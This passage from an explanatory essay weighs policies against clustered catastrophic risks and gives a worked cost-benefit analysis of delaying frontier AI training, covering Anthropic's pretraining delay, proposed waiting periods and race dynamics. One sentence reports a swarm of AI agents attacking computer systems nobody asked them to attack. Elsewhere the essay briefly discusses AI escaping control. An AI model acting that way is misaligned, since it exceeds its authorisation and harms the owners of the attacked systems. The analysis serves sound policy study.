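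The result also depends on the assumption that Y lowers each probability by 30%. If the risks are independent, Y has to lower each probability by about 25% to match X, and at 20% it would gain only 3.6 points. If A causes every B, Y has to lower each by 50%. Broad policies may well achieve smaller reductions than these, because a rule written to suit many situations can be weak in each of them.

### The case for replacing single-risk estimates

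A government could go further and stop using single-risk estimates. It might instead set a precautionary limit on the total risk from a cluster, or favour measures that act on shared causes.

One advantage of estimating a policy's effect on the whole cluster is that nobody would count the same lives twice. Suppose the theft of powerful models causes catastrophes A and B, which always occur together, and a policy that halves the chance of theft saves 17 million expected lives. An AI agency and a biosecurity agency could each claim all 17 million, for a total of 34 million, as many as the government would save by eliminating both catastrophes.

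Separate estimates can also lead every agency to reject a good policy. If Y costs as much as saving 12 million lives is worth, the agency responsible for A would reject it because Y prevents only 10.2 million expected deaths from A. The agency responsible for B would do the same. But if the risks are independent, Y prevents 18.7 million expected deaths in total.

The strongest argument for broad policies may be that their estimated benefits depend less on uncertain numbers. Across the five rows of the table, Y prevents between 10.2 million and 18.7 million expected deaths, while X prevents between zero and 17 million. Baum and Barrett point out that if one action reduces two risks, the relative size of those risks matters less. Suppose one of the two independent risks, A and B, is 10% and the other is 1%, but nobody knows which is which. Y lowers the total risk by about 3.2 percentage points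 either way, while X lowers it by 5 points if A is the larger risk and by less than half a point if B is.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, makes a further case for broad interventions. It divides the sources of danger into malicious use, races between developers, accidents within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. A race could lead a company to spend less on security, and someone could then steal its model and use it in an attack. A race could also lead researchers to mistake a general advance in capability for progress on safety, which would leave less time to learn how to control the next system. Slowing the race would therefore reduce the other three dangers too.

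Hendrycks and his co-authors add that society may "drift into danger" if it gets used to smaller harms, and that public support for dealing with a range of AI risks is growing. They conclude that people trying to prevent existential catastrophe shouldn't rely only on targeted work such as research on controlling AI. Their argument shows that an estimate for one risk can miss some of the benefits of a broad measure, but not that a dollar spent on broad measures does more good than one spent on targeted work. They also say that keeping AI systems under control requires a larger share of technical work than the other three problems do.

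### The case against

A broad category of risk always looks at least as dangerous as any narrower category within it. The risk from AI can't be smaller than the risk from language models. A government that funded categories according to their size would therefore favour the broadest ones. In the example, combining A and B turns two risks of 10% into one of 19%, although the dangers themselves haven't changed. Splitting risks can mislead in the opposite direction, since ten separate risks of 1% may each seem too small to address. A government should base its budget on how much each dollar would lower the risk, however it labels that risk.

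Responsibility can also become unclear. NASA runs the US programme for defending against asteroids, so it is clearly accountable if that work is neglected. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires sixteen groups of senior officials to be involved in the assessment, and each could reasonably expect another department to pay for work on a shared cause.

The success of policies that cover several risks is also harder to measure. An inspector can order harmless pieces of DNA that resemble a dangerous virus and count how many suppliers fail to notice. There is no comparable test of whether society has become more resilient. Willis and colleagues suggest testing plans against many different scenarios. This would expose some weaknesses but wouldn't measure how much the plans improve safety.

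The most serious objection is that governments still have to divide up limited money. Willis and colleagues list dozens of possible measures, but their table gives neither costs nor effects, so it can't help a government choose between vaccine research and bomb shelters. A limit on the total risk from a cluster would prevent regulators from approving a series of individually acceptable dangers, but somebody would have to estimate that total. And when two broad policies compete for the same money, a government can't tell which is better just from knowing that both are broad.

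### Using the cluster to set the scope

These objections apply only to dropping single-risk estimates, which a government can keep while considering risks together. It could use the cluster to decide which harms count and which links to examine, then use single-risk estimates to compare measures within the cluster. The analyst would estimate how far each measure lowers A or B, then work out the effect on the total.

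The single-risk estimate would often be enough. If two measures act only on A and prevent the same kinds of accident, the one that lowers A more is at least as good, however A and B are linked. Analysts need the wider calculation when choosing between a measure against A and one against B or a shared cause.

They also need it when choosing several measures. Suppose the government can now afford two policies of equal cost, and Policy Z would halve B just as X halves A. If the risks are independent, Y is the best single choice, but X and Z are the best pair. They lower the total by 9.25 points, compared with about 8.7 for Y with either X or Z. Martin and Pindyck similarly found that adopting the best policy first can lead to the wrong set. If A causes every B, the best pair is X and Y, which lowers the total by 6.5 points, compared with 5 for X and Z.

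The analysis needs to include a danger to civilisation only if doing so could change the decision. Based on figures from Willis and colleagues, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in the next twenty years is about 0.13%. Even if an eruption would kill everyone in the United States, including it as an independent risk would reduce the number of expected deaths X prevents by only about 20,000, from 15.3 million. An analyst comparing X with Y could safely leave out the eruption risk, but not the link between A and B, which can reverse the choice.

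## A worked evaluation: delaying the training of more capable models

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He did so because AI had begun to speed up the research that improves AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

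Delay is hard to evaluate because it gives people time to reduce one danger but leaves them exposed to others for longer. A single-risk estimate would count only the first effect.

### The proposals and Anthropic's own delay

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to help build the next one, and a government agency could extend this wait. The government could also block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits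 are great, and that companies can build AI safely.

Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from making models more capable to alignment and related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

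The general idea has wide support in the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September call within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), although Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had opposed slowing down two days earlier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs the November proposals as a minimum but calls Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate.

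Critics doubt both Anthropic's motives and its measures. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry can't restrain itself and that embedded evaluators will achieve little without government penalties behind them. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows to 85 instead of stopping. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the announcement changed very little.

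### How much later dangerous AI would arrive

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate, described in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, comes from the group's model of how fast AI improves as it takes over AI research. The key assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can keep finding better methods, so the later training run starts from a better position and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

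A waiting period has a larger effect in the AI Futures model because it recurs. The table combines Lifland's results with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same model.

| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
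| 60 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | about 2 months later | about 5 months later | not estimated |

Lifland gives single ranges for a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the table shows one end of each range for 60 days and the other for 90. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls the assumptions behind them generous, because the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They conclude that the proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

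Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if research catches up enough that dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, Anthropic loses only about two or three days of its lead in reaching them. Estimates of the delay's safety benefit and its competitive harm should therefore assume the same amount of catching up.

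### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which build up over time, from step risks (also called transition risks), which come with a move to a new state of the world. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, illustrates state risk with asteroids. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so each year without a defence adds to the total risk. A step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

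People facing only state risks should hurry to a safer state. People facing only a step risk should wait if waiting makes the step safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares facing both kinds of risk to needing risky heart surgery. A patient can postpone the operation in the hope of a better surgeon, but might die of the disease in the meantime.

### The break-even calculation

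Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and other catastrophes carry a background risk of 0.1% a year until a successful transition ends that risk. A six-month delay adds 0.05 percentage points of background risk. If the delay also lowers the transition risk from 10% to 9.9%, it removes 0.1 points. Total risk therefore falls by about 0.05 points, which means about 170,000 fewer expected deaths in the United States if either kind of catastrophe would kill everyone there.

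More generally, the change in total risk is approximately

(b₀ − b₁) × t − s

where b₀ is the yearly background risk during the wait, b₁ is the yearly background risk after a successful transition, t is the length of the delay in years, and s is the number of points it takes off the transition risk. A negative result favours delay. Here the delay breaks even if the background risk is 0.2% a year instead of 0.1%, or if it makes the transition safer by only one part in 200.

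With the same numbers, if each further six months of delay removes a hundredth of the remaining transition risk, waiting is worthwhile until that risk has fallen to about 5%, which takes roughly 35 years. This would require safety research to keep up that pace for decades and the background risk to stay low.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison using estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Its rough guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. State risks such as nuclear war and asteroids add only about 0.003 points a year, so on these estimates a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. A reader objected to the assumption of a constant one-point reduction, since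 going from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than going from 50% to 49%.

The essay's conclusion is less certain once it includes other step risks, such as engineered pandemics, which it puts at about 8% this century. It suggests that faster AI might lower total risk if these dangers together exceed the danger from AI. But the break-even depends on how much a year's delay changes each risk, not on which is larger. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, still far below one point. The case for speed holds only if those dangers are concentrated in a few years that an earlier superintelligence could make safe.

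### When AI changes the background risk

Bostrom thinks the world may become more dangerous as AI approaches human level, because specialised systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war. If the background risk during the wait is 0.3% a year, a six-month delay adds 0.15 percentage points of background risk and reduces the risk from the more capable models by 0.1 points, so total risk goes up.

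The effect of a delay depends on which models cause the higher risk. If models already in use cause it, any delay prolongs the dangerous period. If it comes from the models whose training the government delays, the dangerous period starts six months later and needn't last any longer. The risk during the extra half-year then stays at the old rate of 0.1%, and the delay still lowers total risk.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) examine the case for speed more formally, treating state risk and transition risk separately. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, and people have to pass through a dangerous level to reach a safe one, slowing down keeps them in danger for longer. At 0.5% a year, a dangerous stage that lasts ten years carries a risk of almost 5%, and one that lasts five years carries about half that. This argument is strong unless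 the extra years themselves make people safer, for example by giving safety research or regulation time to work, in which case the result depends on how much those efforts achieve.

The opposite assumption, that a successful transition ends all other risk, favours speed and may be too optimistic. If the transition ended only half the background risk, the six-month delay would add 0.025 points of risk instead of 0.05. If it ended none, the delay would add nothing, because people would face that risk either way. In the invented example with two risks, an AI-assisted pandemic (B) has a 10% probability over twenty years, or about 0.5% a year. If a well-controlled superintelligence would end B, six months of delay adds about 0.26 points, more than twice the amount by which it reduces the risk of loss of control (A).

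Bostrom's own analysis also counts ordinary deaths, assuming that superintelligence would cure disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 31 million in six months, which is 0.4% of the world's population. If a successful transition would have saved nearly all of them, a six-month delay must reduce the transition risk by about 0.4 percentage points to break even, eight times as much as before. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in extinction risk.

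### When rivals do not wait

A company that waits alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays Anthropic's earlier remark that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider deliberation that is missing. Suppose the risk from the transition is two percentage points higher if a rival gets there first. A delay that makes a rival 2.5 percentage points more likely to get there first adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, which cancels the whole gain.

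The margin is even smaller if the companies differ more. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if anyone else does. Raising a rival's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point would then be enough to cancel the gain. However, any company could believe that it is the careful one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that people who mainly value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be good for humanity, so rivals might not wait even if safety techniques were shared with them.

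These objections apply much less to a law that binds every US developer, but such a law would not bind developers in China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, much longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. In the meantime, a domestic slowdown might slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. If they depend heavily on American models, a US delay would shorten the lead by less than the length of the delay.

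OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond certain limits, based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other methods, partly because companies could game the measure. Perplexity also wouldn't capture progress made after pretraining.

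### Time gained before or after a threshold

A six-month delay may reduce risk far more at one stage than at another. Bostrom expects safety work to progress moderately before human-level AI exists, very fast for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, and then more and more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If a six-month pause at that stage cut the transition risk by a tenth (one percentage point), the delay would be worthwhile even at a background risk of 0.3% a year.

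On this view, delaying pretraining now uses the time too early. Amodei would reply that today's models are already "an almost endless gold mine" of information about how to build AI well, and that better security has to be in place before there is anything to steal. The proposed waiting period fits Bostrom's account better, because evaluators would already have the finished model.

Delaying training could also make the next model a larger jump in capability, because better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. If risk has a threshold, a larger jump is more likely to cross it without warning from an intermediate model. In the invented case, a jump that made the transition riskier by a hundredth would cancel the safety gain and leave only the 0.05 points of added background risk. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) instead proposes that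 companies keep training a model but use each new version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor.

Delay can also come too late, as in the earlier example of a danger index already far above any plausible threshold. If an existing model is dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe, postponing its successor does not remove that danger.

### Safeguards that need the same six months

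The value of a delay depends on what else gets done in the meantime. Suppose a testing law would reduce the risk from the transition by a twentieth, but needs six months to take effect and would arrive too late without the delay. Including the original reduction of a hundredth, the delay would then reduce the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. If we held all other policies fixed, we would estimate a reduction of only 0.1 points.

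But safeguards that need the same delay can also fail together. If there is a 50% chance that competition ends the delay before either improvement is ready, the expected saving falls to 0.3 points.

Some of the apparent benefit may have been possible without a delay. Anthropic could have moved 100 people to alignment work and still started pretraining in November. If that move accounted for the whole improvement in safety, and the company would have made it anyway, the delay itself did not improve safety.

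### The conditions that reverse the answer

The table shows the six-month example with one condition changed at a time. All figures are in percentage points, and a minus sign means risk falls.

| Condition | Background risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Successful AI ends none of the background risk | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Existing AI has raised the background risk to 0.3% a year | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
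| A rival, two points riskier, becomes 10 points likelier to finish first | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| The pause comes once the real system exists and cuts its risk by a tenth | +0.05 | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| Stored-up progress cancels the safety gain | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| A model already in use is past the threshold | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| The delay gives a testing law time to take effect | +0.05 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
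| The safety work would have happened anyway | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |

The conditions under which delay would raise total risk could well hold. *Differential technological development* reached a similar conclusion with a simple model based on survey results. It found that faster AI could easily reduce the most extreme risks overall, but that other plausible values for a few parameters, all very hard to estimate, would reverse the result. The rows with a plus sign are mostly arguments against particular kinds of delay, such as one company waiting alone or stopping training while research continues. A waiting period that binds every developer avoids many of these problems.

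People who think a short delay does too little mainly object to its length. If the safety gain is proportional to the time gained, a delay of two and a half days lowers total risk by about 0.0007 points, a seventieth of the reduction from a six-month delay. Anthropic's delay could reduce risk by more than that if the weeks of security work prevent a theft, because this benefit doesn't depend on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

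For someone who starts from a 50% transition risk, even the full six-month delay looks inadequate. Cutting that risk by a hundredth would remove half a percentage point, ten times the added background risk, but still leave a risk of 49.5%. Critics who want to stop now hold roughly this position, as does the AI Futures Project, whose plan to hold off superintelligence until 2040 is described in Axios' *First look* (2026). They can accept every minus sign in the table and still think the proposed delays are far too short.
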